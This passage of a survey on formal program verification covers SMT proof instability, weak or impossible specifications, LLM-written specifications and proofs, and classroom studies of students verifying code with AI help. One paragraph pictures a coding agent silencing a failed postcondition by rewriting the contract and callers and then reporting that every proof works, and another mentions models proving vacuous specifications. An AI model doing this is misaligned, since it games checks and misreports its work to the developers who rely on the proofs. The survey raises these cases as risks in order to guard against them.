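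Four of the 14 Dafny users named frame conditions as a source of brittleness. Three blamed large contexts, meaning all the facts sent with a query, which could reach gigabytes. Two participants found that contexts grew as they proved higher-level properties, because contracts, frame conditions and function definitions accumulated, even though contracts are supposed to keep contexts small. One doubted that the project would still work at twice its size.

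Most of a large context is irrelevant to the property being proved. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant context. In one Verus project, the file containing an unstable lemma defined six functions and imported 27 other packages. The instability came from an unrelated function in one of those packages, which a developer would have had little reason to suspect. Hiding that function's definition made the proof stable.

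### Measuring instability

Until 2023, the evidence consisted mostly of complaints from verification projects. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, then took 17,043 queries from six projects and produced variants that should make no difference. They shuffled the order of statements, renamed symbols or changed the random seed, with 60 variants for each method and 60 seconds for each attempt. Roughly, they called a query unstable if the solver proved between 5% and 95% of its variants. With the newest version of the solver Z3 at the time, 2.6% of queries were unstable, but the projects differed widely:

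| Project | Verification tool | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo (security hypervisor) | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partial rewrite | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV (storage system) | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, with linear types | Dafny | 5,600 | 3.1% |
| DICE\* (secure start-up) | F\* | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| vWasm (compiler) | F\* | 1,755 | 0.2% |

Five percent of Komodo's queries amounts to 103 proofs, and an edit elsewhere might break any of them. The figures probably understate the problem developers face, because the queries came from finished projects whose developers had already fixed the worst cases.

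Simpler reasoning about memory, including frame conditions, may not be enough to keep proofs stable if the rest of the context stays large. One of the two versions of VeriBetrKV uses linear types, which restrict how many names can refer to the same data and so leave the verifier much less aliasing to rule out. Its proofs were faster than the other version's, but barely more stable with the solver version the developers had used, and no more stable with the newest one.

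New solver versions often made queries less stable. Between two releases of Z3 less than a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Of these, 192 were traced to two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" formula. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds left the share of unstable queries in two Dafny projects about the same.

Later measurements suggest that newer tools are less brittle. In ten Verus projects, Zhou and colleagues found 70 unstable queries out of 7,584, or about 1%. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (December 2025) reports a similar test on four Verus projects, where giving the solver more background facts slightly increased instability in most of them. In one project, the number of unstable queries rose from zero to one out of 363.

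*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested 60,000 query variants with two solvers. Up to 9% of randomly chosen queries and up to 29% of queries chosen for being hard were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Slower queries also had solving times that varied more relative to their average. The queries came from other kinds of program analysis and a solver competition, so the percentages don't carry over to Dafny or Verus, but the link between difficulty and instability fits what Dafny users report.

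Some of the problem can be fixed in the solver. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues proposed that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems, although solvers will always need heuristics. Their later work supports this for the purse example above. They changed Z3 to keep the lowest depth it finds for each value, and version 5.0 includes the change. On 5,500 variants of 55 queries, mostly from Dafny projects and chosen largely for persistent instability, "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts only fell from 1,813 to 1,779, so almost a third of the variants still timed out.

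### What brittleness costs developers

Developers notice the failures even at a rate of 1% or 3%. Of the 29 practitioners in the study by Brugger and colleagues, 12 brought up proof maintenance and eight complained of unstable proofs. One described changing a definition slightly and then seeing "random proofs" fail in the project's automated checks. A Dafny user told Mugnier and colleagues about a major refactoring that took a month. Three other users had never encountered a brittle proof, probably because their proofs were simple.

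Five Dafny users tracked the solver's resource count, which measures how many operations a proof takes. Some set a low limit so a proof would fail while still easy to fix, but nobody had a reliable way to choose the limit, and two had to raise it as the project grew. Others raised the limit just to get a proof through, which postpones the problem. One participant insisted on stopping all other work after any timeout until the cause was clear.

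Breaking a proof into small lemmas gives the solver less to search through, but each lemma needs its own statement and each small method needs its own contract. A developer who later moves code between methods has to rewrite those contracts. Users can also hide definitions from the solver. In Dafny, `opaque` hides a function's body and `reveal` shows it where a proof needs it. This keeps contexts small, but the user has to know which proofs depend on which definitions. Adding assertions can make a slow proof almost immediate, but two participants also removed assertions because they enlarged the context.

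Four participants used style guides or similar rules to reduce Dafny's automation. One wanted the tool to be "as stupid as possible" and accepted longer proofs in return. Restricting automation worked for the vWasm developers, who switched off the solver's support for products of variables, chose triggers by hand and limited their use of "for all" statements. Almost none of their queries were unstable. But this took a great deal of manual work, and the main reason to choose an auto-active verifier is to reduce that work.

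### Changing verified code with more confidence

In the same interviews, however, several Dafny users said verification made it easier to change code, because they could try aggressive optimizations and learn at once if they had broken something. Two had removed run-time checks on arguments. For example, if the verifier has proved that every caller of `withdraw` respects `amount <= balance`, the method doesn't need to check this at run time. One participant in Brugger's study also said that understanding the code better could lead to faster code.

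Yet four participants in that study thought verification suited code that changes little. Both views make sense if they concern different kinds of change. Someone who rewrites the body of `withdraw` but keeps its contract only has to prove that method again, apart from any brittle proofs that fail spuriously. Someone who adds a fee to each withdrawal has to change the postcondition and then revisit every caller that relied on the old balance. Failed proofs in those callers are useful because they show the developer which code the fee affects, but spurious failures make that code harder to identify.

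### Can a model keep the proofs working?

Automatic repair is well suited to proofs that break after a solver update. The code and contracts stay the same, so the tool only has to find new helper annotations, and the verifier checks the result. The experiments with Verus showed that models already do this well when writing a proof for the first time. A repair tool can also start from the old proof, which should make the job easier.

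Some unstable proofs can be repaired without a language model. Cazamariposas takes a query that succeeds in some variants and fails in others, and compares which general statements the solver applied in each case. It then removes a suspicious statement, or replaces it with the specific instances that the successful proof used, and tests whether the new query is stable. It repaired 431 of 615 unstable queries (70%), and 375 of those repairs involved only one statement. The developer still has to translate the repair into source code, for instance by hiding a function.

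Its full stability test runs 180 variants, each for up to 60 seconds on the Dafny and F\* queries, so one test could take three hours of solver time. The tool may have to test 20 candidate repairs for one proof, which would take 60 hours in the worst case. Most tests should finish much sooner, and they can run in parallel.

A simple repair loop saves solver time by accepting the first version that passes, but this can let brittle proofs accumulate. Suppose a proof succeeds in only 20% of its variants, and a model makes ten small edits, each producing a new variant. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The loop would probably accept one of these versions, and the proof would probably fail again after the next unrelated change. To prevent this, the tool would have to spend more solver time testing several variants before accepting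 a repair.

Proofs written by models can also break when no SMT solver is involved. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) presents RefactorProof, a test that starts with a valid Lean proof, changes the program without changing its behaviour, and checks whether the same proof still works. The proofs the researchers inspected depended on implementation details, such as the exact form of an expression. Many of the failures they examined could be repaired by changing one name. This suggests that the finding about brittle proofs carries over to AI-assisted tools, but that many repairs are small.

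Proofs are harder to repair after a real change to the code. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system that uses tests to find defects in a verified compiler and a coding agent to fix them. When a fix changes verified code, the agent also updates the correctness proofs. The researchers knew of no earlier system in which automatic code repairs led to automatic proof updates.

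This work is so new that there is little evidence of how often such repairs succeed in ordinary projects or what they cost per proof. A useful evaluation would replay a project's past code changes and solver updates and record successful repairs, computing costs and changed contracts. Success rates for first-time proofs are only a rough substitute, because a developer's latest edit may have introduced a bug.

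If a developer adds the withdrawal fee by mistake, the failed postcondition is the warning. An agent with permission to edit contracts could quickly remove that warning by changing the postcondition to include the fee and adjusting all the callers, then report that every proof works again. A person should therefore approve any change an agent makes to a contract during a repair.

Cheap proof repair therefore probably removes much of the tedious work after solver updates and harmless edits, though developers may have to wait for it. They still have to decide whether a proof failed for a good reason.

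### Does it matter if nobody can read the proof?

The evidence so far on using models to maintain proofs is somewhat encouraging, though people may end up with proofs they can't follow. In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) gave five models 187 theorems about a Haskell library and 579 about distributed systems, all in the proof assistant Rocq. Each model had one attempt per theorem and saw no error messages. The best success rates were 52% and 31% respectively, from models now well over a year old.

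Some of the generated proofs were much shorter than the human ones. For one theorem about distributed systems, the original proof took 29 steps and OpenAI's o4-mini's proof took four, because the theorem just before it stated nearly the same thing in reverse. In another case, two models replaced a proof that listed about a dozen internal definitions with a single line. Renaming one of those definitions can't break that line, but it relies on Rocq's automatic search, which may behave differently in a later version. The researchers chose these examples because they were interesting, and they did not test how well the proofs survived changes. Some generated proofs also failed in odd ways, such as repeating the same step over and over, but Rocq rejects those.

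The library project would make a good maintenance test because it depends on a 2019 version of Rocq and most of its code does not work with later versions.

Dafny users already leave most proofs unread, reviewing specifications closely but trusting the verifier to check the proofs. One participant sometimes read proofs when maintainability was a concern, and asked for a comment or an assertion if a proof was too hard to understand. Maintainability is a weaker reason to read proofs if a model maintains them, but it matters again whenever the model can't fix a proof and a person has to take over.

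Dafny proofs are also written inside the code. Two participants complained that this made methods harder to read, and one suggested a review tool that hides everything except the executable code. A reviewer reading hundreds of generated assertions could also easily miss an `assume` or a weakened postcondition. A similar view for contracts and assumptions would let a team keep messy proofs without reading them. The proofs would still need to be stable and fast to check, because the verifier rechecks them after every change.

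## Checking that a specification says what was meant

When an agent changes a contract to make a proof succeed, somebody has to judge whether the new contract still expresses what was intended. Any contract needs the same check, whoever wrote it, because a program can be fully proved against a contract that is wrong.

### Two errors that a verifier accepts

Suppose the author of `withdraw` writes a looser postcondition, which requires only that the balance does not rise. Every correct withdrawal satisfies it, but so does this one:

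```java
/*@ normal_behavior
  @ requires 0 <= amount && amount <= balance;
  @ assignable balance;
  @ ensures balance <= \old(balance);
  @*/
void withdraw(int amount) {
    balance = 0;
}
```

A customer who has 10 in the purse and asks for 3 ends up with 0 instead of 7. The proof succeeds because 0 is no greater than 10 and the class invariant allows an empty purse. The postcondition and the invariant accept all 11 final balances from 0 to 10, though only 7 is correct. A method that left the balance at 10, letting the customer spend the same money again, would also pass.

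The second error is in the precondition. Suppose the author keeps the exact postcondition but adds `requires balance < 0`, perhaps by confusing the case the method should reject with the case it should accept. The verifier assumes the precondition and the invariant together. If *b* is the balance on entry, *a* the amount and *b′* the balance at the end, the obligation is:

```
(b ≥ 0  ∧  b < 0  ∧  0 ≤ a  ∧  a ≤ b)   →   (b′ = b − a  ∧  b′ ≥ 0)
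```

No number is both negative and non-negative, so the precondition has the same effect as `requires false`, and the verifier accepts any method body. Neither `balance < 0` nor `balance >= 0` looks wrong by itself, and in a long class they may be hundreds of lines apart. As with the contract for `twice`, the problem would show up only when verifying a caller.

A verifier catches contracts that require too much of the code, but not contracts that require too little. If the postcondition requires something the code does not do, or the precondition allows an input the code cannot handle, the proof fails and somebody investigates.

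### How practitioners look for such errors

Ten of the 14 Dafny users interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues relied on code review. One participant's team reviewed the specification first, then the implementation, and last the code Dafny generates in a language such as Java. Another participant said that review was the only time to check whether preconditions and postconditions were strong enough. Participants with a background in formal methods tended to focus on specifications, while software engineers paid more attention to the code that would run. Three participants complained about the size of reviews, since one change can affect the specification, the proof and the generated code.

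Reading a specification is also hard. One practitioner told Brugger and colleagues, who describe unguided manual review as error-prone, that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". This may be partly because a reader can trace code with sample values to find its result, whereas a postcondition describes a set of acceptable results, and the reader has to think of results that it should exclude.

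To make this check easier, four Dafny users look for preconditions that the proof does not need. The `applyDiscount` method from the earlier example requires `percent` to be at most 100, but guarantees only that the result is not negative, which would also hold for 150 percent. The unused limit suggests that the writer forgot to state another guarantee, probably that the result should not exceed the original number. The participant who supplied the example advises starting with the tightest postcondition and then choosing the most permissive precondition that still works.

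The rule does not catch every weak postcondition. In the faulty contract for `withdraw`, the original body needs `0 <= amount` to keep the balance from rising and `amount <= balance` to preserve the invariant, so the precondition has no unused part to make a reviewer suspicious. Even the improved contract for `applyDiscount` does not specify whether the method returns the discount or the discounted price. For a price of 100 and a discount of 20 percent, the method returns 20, the size of the discount, but someone who read only its name might expect 80, the price after the discount. The contract allows either result because both lie between 0 and 100.

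Two participants reduced this kind of ambiguity by linking each postcondition to a sentence in plain English. They wrote requirements using fixed keywords such as MUST and MAY, and avoided pseudocode because it would make them think about a particular implementation. The Duvet tool then copied each requirement into the code as a comment, and a developer wrote the formal postcondition directly below it. A reviewer can compare the two and see which requirements have no postcondition yet. The participants found this effective, but the English version is one more document to maintain.

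Testing can check a specification without relying on someone reading it. Every participant who had built substantial verified software also tested it, and six used tests to compare a specification with an implementation or with expected behaviour. One team, whose verified code was going to replace an older system, ran both in parallel and compared their answers, which is known as shadow mode. The team had already tested the verified code on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, but months in shadow mode on real data still revealed seven or eight differences. The participant who described this method called it the "gold standard" and said it convinced people that the new code was ready.

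A parallel run would expose the purse-emptying `withdraw` at the first withdrawal that should leave money in the purse. But it shows only that the two systems behave differently, and people have to decide which one is right. Teams that had to stay compatible changed the specification and the verified code to match the old behaviour, which could also write an old bug into the specification. A new product has no old system to compare with, and six of the 14 participants were verifying new implementations of new specifications.

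### What trained readers miss

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" although it was missing half of its content. GPT-4 had written it in Dafny for a method that finds the common elements of two arrays, *a* and *b*. One postcondition forbids duplicates in the result. The other amounts to this, for every value *x*:

```
x ∈ result   →   (x ∈ a  ∧  x ∈ b)
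```

In words, everything in the result has to occur in both arrays. Both postconditions are true of the right answer, but they are also true of an empty result, so a method that always returns an empty list would pass. For the arrays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it would return an empty list instead of 2 and 3. Making the arrow point both ways fixes this by also requiring every common element to be in the result. Across the whole evaluation, automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed. These counts include only the errors that were found, so they do not give the rate at which readers overlook errors.

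Experts also make such mistakes when they write specifications themselves. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, examined a reference specification from CLEVER, a set of specification tasks for the proof assistant Lean. The task was to compute the area of a triangle from a side *a* and a height *h*. The author evidently meant to treat a side of zero separately, but the first condition governs the whole formula:

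```
a = 0   →   ( result = 0   ∧   (a ≠ 0  →  2·result / a = h) )
```

A triangle with a side of 2 and a height of 3 has an area of 3. But because *a* is not 0, the reference formula places no condition on the result, so even 999 satisfies it. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification for the same task correctly required half the product of the two lengths. A benchmark that scored models by agreement with its reference would have marked that specification as wrong.

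In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 master's and doctoral students, all trained in the notation, to rate model-written specifications of 14 functions. SpecSyn is a tool for C programs from the team behind SpecGen. For each function, the students saw versions from four tools and a reference version, without knowing which was which. They rated how well each specification captured what the function was meant to do, on a scale from one to five. SpecSyn averaged 4.07, SpecGen 3.92 and the reference specifications 3.95. The differences were not statistically significant.

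These ratings do not show that the students would have caught errors. Nobody had planted any, and the students were asked for an overall impression. They could also see the code, and `balance <= \old(balance)` is a clear and true description of what `withdraw` does. A reader could reasonably give it a four without noticing what it leaves out.

The weakest tool received the lowest average rating, 1.62, but the ratings distinguished less well between the better tools. SpecSyn and SpecGen received similar ratings, although with GPT-5 their average recall against the reference specifications was 76% and 60% over the full set of programs. The rated functions may have been easier than the rest, because Ma and colleagues chose them from functions for which every tool had produced output. A more direct test would be to delete a clause from some of the specifications and count how many readers notice.

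### Errors in generated specifications

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give one of the few error rates based on expert review. They had language models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises from LeetCode. Each specification contained a readable postcondition and a second version that Lean could run on test cases. To enter the collection, a specification had to compile, pass its tests and pass review by other language models.

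The researchers then reviewed the specifications and reference programs for 300 of the exercises by hand and found errors in 21 exercises. Attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one more, for a total of 22, or about 7%. At that rate, about 200 of the other 2,737 exercises would also have errors. LeetCode exercises have clear descriptions and known answers, so specifications based on ordinary requirements probably contain more errors.

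Proofs and human review found different errors. Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the readable and executable postconditions were equivalent for all 3,037 exercises. This exposed errors in 31 exercises that had passed both the tests and the judges. Most were in the readable version, which the tests never run. But an equivalence proof cannot reveal a misreading of the exercise that both versions share. The manual review found nine such errors.

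Wang and colleagues also trained models on this material. Their larger model produced at least one acceptable specification in four attempts for 84.3% of the 300 reviewed exercises. They used tests and model judges to decide what was acceptable. The same kinds of check had missed the 22 faulty exercises, so some of the accepted specifications are probably wrong too.

A test-based score can miss an impossible precondition. Nair and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with a small requirement: given an integer *x*, return any larger integer *y*. They wrote several specifications for it and tested them with the inputs −1, 0 and 1. For each input they supplied two valid outputs, *x* + 1 and *x* + 2, and two invalid ones, *x* and *x* − 1.

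| Precondition | Postcondition | Valid outputs accepted | Invalid outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | *y* ≥ *x* | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | *y* = *x* + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Impossible | *y* > *x* | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last specification has a perfect postcondition, but no program has to satisfy it. An evaluation that reported only the two middle columns of scores would rate it as highly as the first specification. Nair and colleagues wrote these examples themselves, and their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol did not measure how often models write overly strict preconditions. In those experiments, 357 of the 469 results that did not pass the tests came with errors in the evaluation software, so a low score was often not evidence of a flawed specification.

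Weak postconditions are common, at least with models from 2025. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) collects 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. The Java postconditions use JML, the notation of the `withdraw` contract. The benchmark counts a set of postconditions as correct if the original method never violates it in the project's tests. It counts the set as complete if it also rules out all the faulty versions of the method in the benchmark, usually more than 20. By these definitions, `balance <= \old(balance)` is correct but incomplete.

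GPT-5 wrote correct postconditions in 48% of attempts and complete ones in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct ones in 63% but complete ones in only 21%. A set of postconditions counts as complete only if it rules out every faulty version of the program, so these completeness figures are much lower than the average of about 60% that Ayon and Ahmed reported for the share of altered programs that annotations ruled out.

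When Zhang and Zhai added a short guide to the notation, the share of Claude's results that were correct rose to 81%, but the share that were complete rose only to 28%. The guide helped with a common mistake in JML, using `\old` on a variable that did not exist before the call. It helped much less with choosing what the postconditions should cover.

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 undetected faulty versions to find out what the specifications lacked. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for instance by giving only its type or a broad range. In 16%, they left part of an object's state unconstrained, as the weak contract for `withdraw` does. Completeness also fell from 32% to 19%, on average across five models, when a Java method depended on other code in its project, as most methods in object-oriented programs do.

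### Examples, mutated programs and sign-off

If people have trouble seeing what a specification leaves out, a tool can turn the problem into smaller questions. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, asks about concrete examples. Suppose a user requests a method for taking money out of a purse and adds that customers must never overdraw. TiCoder would proceed roughly like this:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs. One might refuse to withdraw 12 from a purse of 10 and leave the balance at 10. Another might pay out what is there and leave 0.
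2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree, such as this one.
3. It shows the user an example, "withdrawing 12 from a purse of 10 leaves 10", and the user answers yes, no or undefined.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer and keeps the approved example as a test.

In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with the tool. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and the developers judged code rather than formal specifications. The method also depends on differences between the candidate programs, so if they all implement the same wrong interpretation of the request, TiCoder won't prompt the user about it.

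Approved examples can test a specification before any code exists. For example, withdrawing 3 from a purse of 10 should leave 7. The specification should accept this example and reject it if the tool changes the final balance. The weak postcondition for `withdraw` accepts 7 and rejects 13, but it also accepts 0 and 10. The impossible precondition rejects even the unchanged example, because it excludes a purse of 10. This one example exposes both errors, provided the tool checks the precondition as well as the postcondition.

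When code already exists, mutated programs like those Ayon and Ahmed used serve the same purpose. For `withdraw`, the mutations might add the amount instead of subtracting it, delete the assignment or set the balance to 0. The weak postcondition rules out the first change but allows the other two. All three pass under the impossible precondition, which is a clear warning that something is wrong. A reviewer can then consider whether the contract should allow a method that empties the purse, which is much easier than judging whether the contract is right in general.

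After each round, SpecSyn shows a language model the altered programs that passed the specification, and the model tries to strengthen the specification until enough of them fail. Without this step, average recall fell from 76% to 63%. Like other specifications derived from code, the result can preserve a bug. If `withdraw` charged customers twice and one of the altered programs charged them once, SpecSyn would strengthen the specification to exclude the correct version.

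GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) moves the human check to an earlier point. PDD Kit is a prototype that GitHub's research group built with Microsoft Research and presented in November 2026. Its developers warn about "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something that rules out almost nothing. To prevent this, they ask people to agree on the intent before an agent writes the code:

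1. The team states what it wants in plain language, for example that only admin accounts get admin tokens.
2. PDD Kit reads the existing code, asks questions about unclear cases and records the answers in a document.
3. Two reviewers must approve the recorded intent.
4. PDD Kit turns the parts it can formalize into a specification for Verus, and covers the rest with tests.
5. An agent writes the code, and Verus checks it against the specification. If the specification contradicts itself, the team has to make a new decision.

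According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), the developers tried this on the login logic of Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust. Verus found bugs already in the code. The developer reviewed only the intent, not the generated code line by line.

Reviewers who approve an English sentence still depend on its being translated correctly into logic. The sentence about admin tokens could become "if a login returns an admin token, the account is an admin account". A login that never returns a token satisfies that formula, just as the empty list satisfied the specification for common elements. PDD Kit has a language model look for gaps, and testing the formula with examples would also help. One trial on one application is not enough to show how often such translations go wrong.

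### The intent formalization proposal

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants the field to treat this translation as a central research problem. He calls it intent formalization, turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. He observes that agents now write code faster than people can review it, and that errors are harder to spot because the code usually looks right. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping both, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model will implement one reading without confirming it with the user. A specification would define which result is correct, and existing tools could then check the code against it.

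Lahiri describes a range of specifications, so the proposal does not require a full proof for every program. The lightest specifications are a few tests at points where a request is ambiguous. The next level is contracts that the program checks while it runs, followed by contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. The most complete specifications are written in specialized languages and are detailed enough to generate the code. One system used such a language to produce verified parsers for 20 network formats from their published descriptions. Postconditions written by models, a lighter kind of specification, caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

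For object-oriented code, Lahiri suggests using class invariants to reduce the reading, because one good invariant can replace hundreds of statements about individual methods. The invariant of `Purse` rules out a negative balance for every method, but it allows `withdraw` to empty the purse, so it cannot replace the postcondition.

Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can say whether a specification is right. One could therefore object that his proposal replaces reading code with reading specifications, which the practitioner quoted above found harder. Lahiri would spare users most of that reading by asking them about a few well-chosen examples and leaving the rest to automatic checks. The TiCoder results support this approach for small functions. He points out that for larger programs, generating enough candidates to find the ambiguous cases takes a lot of computation.

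Most of the evidence also comes from self-contained functions. Lahiri lists side effects, changing state and concurrency among the unsolved problems, and the drop in completeness for methods that depend on other code suggests that these will be difficult. Developers spend most of their time changing existing programs. A developer who asks for a fee to be added to withdrawals describes only that change and assumes that everything else will stay the same. A useful specification has to cover both the change and the behavior that should stay the same, and it has to fit the existing contracts.

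A more basic difficulty is that people may not have a precise intention to formalize. Eleven of the 29 practitioners in the study by Brugger and colleagues said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. Questions about examples, such as withdrawing 12 from a purse that holds 10, can help people decide what they want. They help less when the answer depends on something nobody has decided yet, such as whether the bank will offer overdrafts next year.

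Some experienced users also doubt that the effort is always worthwhile. One of the Dafny users said that a dozen tests cover every interesting path in most code, and that a proof for all inputs would not make such code any more correct. This view fits Lahiri's range, in which a dozen user-approved tests already count as a specification. Tests that an agent writes for its own code do not offer the same protection, because they may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the request.

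## How people perform when an AI helps them verify a program

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying people and AI models separately. A few small experiments have compared students' work with and without a language model. Students who used Dafny did far better with a model's help, but students who wrote specifications in the B language did no better, and one group of them did clearly worse.

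### A queue and a search tree in Dafny

*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (Carreira, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the object-oriented problems described earlier. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto had 30 minutes to work on each of two Dafny classes, a queue and a binary search tree. Each student could use GPT-4.1 for only one class. The researchers randomized the order of the classes and which one the student could use the model for.

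Each class came with its fields, a constructor and a class invariant. Students had to implement one method from a finished contract. For another method they got only an English description, and had to write both the contract and the code. In the queue, that method adds a value at the end. A simplified version could look like this:

```dafny
method Enqueue(x: int)
  requires Valid() && size < buffer.Length
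  modifies this, buffer
  ensures Valid()
  ensures contents == old(contents) + [x]
{
  buffer[(start + size) % buffer.Length] := x;
  size := size + 1;
  contents := contents + [x];
}
```

The queue stores its values in an array, `buffer`, and continues at the beginning when it reaches the end. The ghost variable `contents`, which exists only for the proof, lists the values in order. The class invariant, `Valid()`, requires value number *i* in `contents` to be at position `(start + i) % buffer.Length` in the array. If the array has four places and two values starting at position 3, the values are at positions 3 and 0, and the next one goes to position 1.

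The verifier will reject a caller that adds two values in a row, even though the contract looks complete. `modifies this` allows the method to replace the array with a different, possibly smaller one, so the verifier can't prove there is room for the second value. The author has to add `ensures buffer == old(buffer)`, and nothing in the English description suggests this.

Carreira and colleagues graded each step of a solution, so students could earn most of the 20 points for a program that Dafny did not accept. These were the average grades:

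| Task | Without GPT-4.1 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implement a method from its contract | 9.90 | 19.52 |
| Specify and implement a method from English | 8.82 | 15.26 |
| Both | 9.36 | 17.39 |

The overall averages differ by 8.03 points. The paper's text gives the gain as 5.04, but this seems to be a mistake, because 8.03 is also the midpoint of the reported 95% interval (4.59 to 11.47). All 14 students passed with the model, compared with five without it. Only one student did worse with the model.

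GPT-4.1 helped less when students had to write the contract. For the methods described in English, the specifications written with it scored an average of 2.92 points lower than the implementations, after the researchers excluded one outlier. Seven of the 14 students got a fully verified solution without having to repair much by hand for the method with a given contract, but only two did for the method described in English.

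Part of the gain may come from how hard the unaided condition was. Students without GPT-4.1 had no internet access, so they couldn't look up Dafny's syntax. One wrote only comments and no code, explaining that they didn't know the grammar well enough. That student scored zero without the model and 19 with it.

The aided grades reflect the model's ability as well as the students'. One student solved both tree methods with a single prompt containing the whole file and the words "solve this". Carreira and colleagues don't report how GPT-4.1 would have scored without a student, so it is hard to know how much the students contributed.

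### What the stronger students did

Carreira and colleagues compared how students with higher and lower grades on the aided problem used the model, to find out which approaches worked. The five students with the highest grades all pasted the full class into the chat, as did seven of the other nine. When one student left out much of the class, the model's answers were wrong because they relied on assumptions about the missing code.

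Three of the top five asked about one method at a time, compared with two of the other nine. Two of the top five started with a partial solution of their own, which nobody else did. Only one of the top five relied entirely on prompts, compared with five of the other nine.

Six of the nine weaker students told the model which approach to take, but only one of the top five did. One student kept asking for lemmas after the model got stuck, and the answers became more complicated without solving the problem. Another student directed the model more successfully. The model couldn't fix an error involving a ghost variable, which executable code cannot use. The student asked which variable could replace `capacity`, the model suggested `buffer.Length`, and the student made the change by hand.

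The groups are small, so the differences may be due to chance. Students probably also give more directions when the model is already failing, so the directions may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The successful student had understood what was wrong and asked a narrow question about it, which is hard to do without knowing some Dafny.

Knowledge also matters after the model has answered. One student used nearly the same prompt as the "solve this" student and also received a correct solution, but did not recognize that it was correct and told the model to revise it.

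Some of the advice that follows from this experiment is already dated. Twelve of the 14 students pasted in the class or copied error messages, which users no longer need to do with a coding agent.

### Specifications in B

Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues found no such benefit from ChatGPT when students at the University of Luxembourg wrote specifications for the B-method (*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, 2025). A B-method specification describes a system through its variables, an invariant they must satisfy, and the operations that change them, so it resembles a class with a class invariant and contracts.

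The researchers tested each group of undergraduates first without ChatGPT and then with it. In 2023, six students used GPT-3.5, and the average correctness of their specifications fell from 77.92% to 59.78%. In 2024, ten students used GPT-4, and the average fell from 73.33% to 70.88%. In their discussion of this study, Carreira and colleagues say that ChatGPT helped students identify key concepts such as the state variables but often got the formal expressions wrong.

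The study had no control group that took both tests without AI, so it does not show that ChatGPT made the students worse. Students may also have tried less hard on the second test, because the first counted for 30% of the course mark and they got no reward for taking part in the second. Still, a benefit as large as the one in the Dafny experiment would probably have been visible.

### Small programs and automatic repair

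The clearest gain in speed comes from a tool that interacts with the verifier on the user's behalf. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* describes a code editor extension that prompts a model for contracts and loop invariants, runs Dafny, and retries if the proof fails. If no attempt succeeds, the extension shows the user the version that came closest to verifying.

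Seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience tried the tool on six small programs, such as a selection sort and a check for prime numbers. Each student annotated three programs with the tool and three by hand, for 42 tasks in total. The students were split into two groups, and one group used the tool on the three programs that the other annotated by hand. The code came with test assertions that would pass only if the contract was right. Students had up to 15 minutes per program.

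Students succeeded in 85.7% of tasks with the tool and 42.1% by hand, taking an average of 6.2 and 11.1 minutes respectively. They rated the tool's usability at 74.6 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, which the researchers interpret as good. There is no comparable rating for working by hand, so the experiment can't show whether students were more satisfied with the tool.

The 42.1% corresponds to eight of 19 tasks, but the students should have done 21 by hand. If two results are missing, the true rate is between 38% and 48%, still far below the rate with the tool. A more important limitation is that the programs were short algorithms on numbers and arrays. None required class invariants or ownership annotations, which caused a lot of trouble in the AutoProof course.

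### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Task | Students | Model | What determined success | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of two Dafny classes | 14 | GPT-4.1 | Graders, with Dafny available to students | 9.36 of 20 | 17.39 of 20 |
| B specifications, 2023 | 6 | GPT-3.5 | Graders, who did not mark proofs | 77.92% | 59.78% |
| B specifications, 2024 | 10 | GPT-4 | Graders, who did not mark proofs | 73.33% | 70.88% |
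| Annotations for small Dafny programs | 7 | Several, chosen by the tool | Dafny and test assertions | 42.1% | 85.7% |

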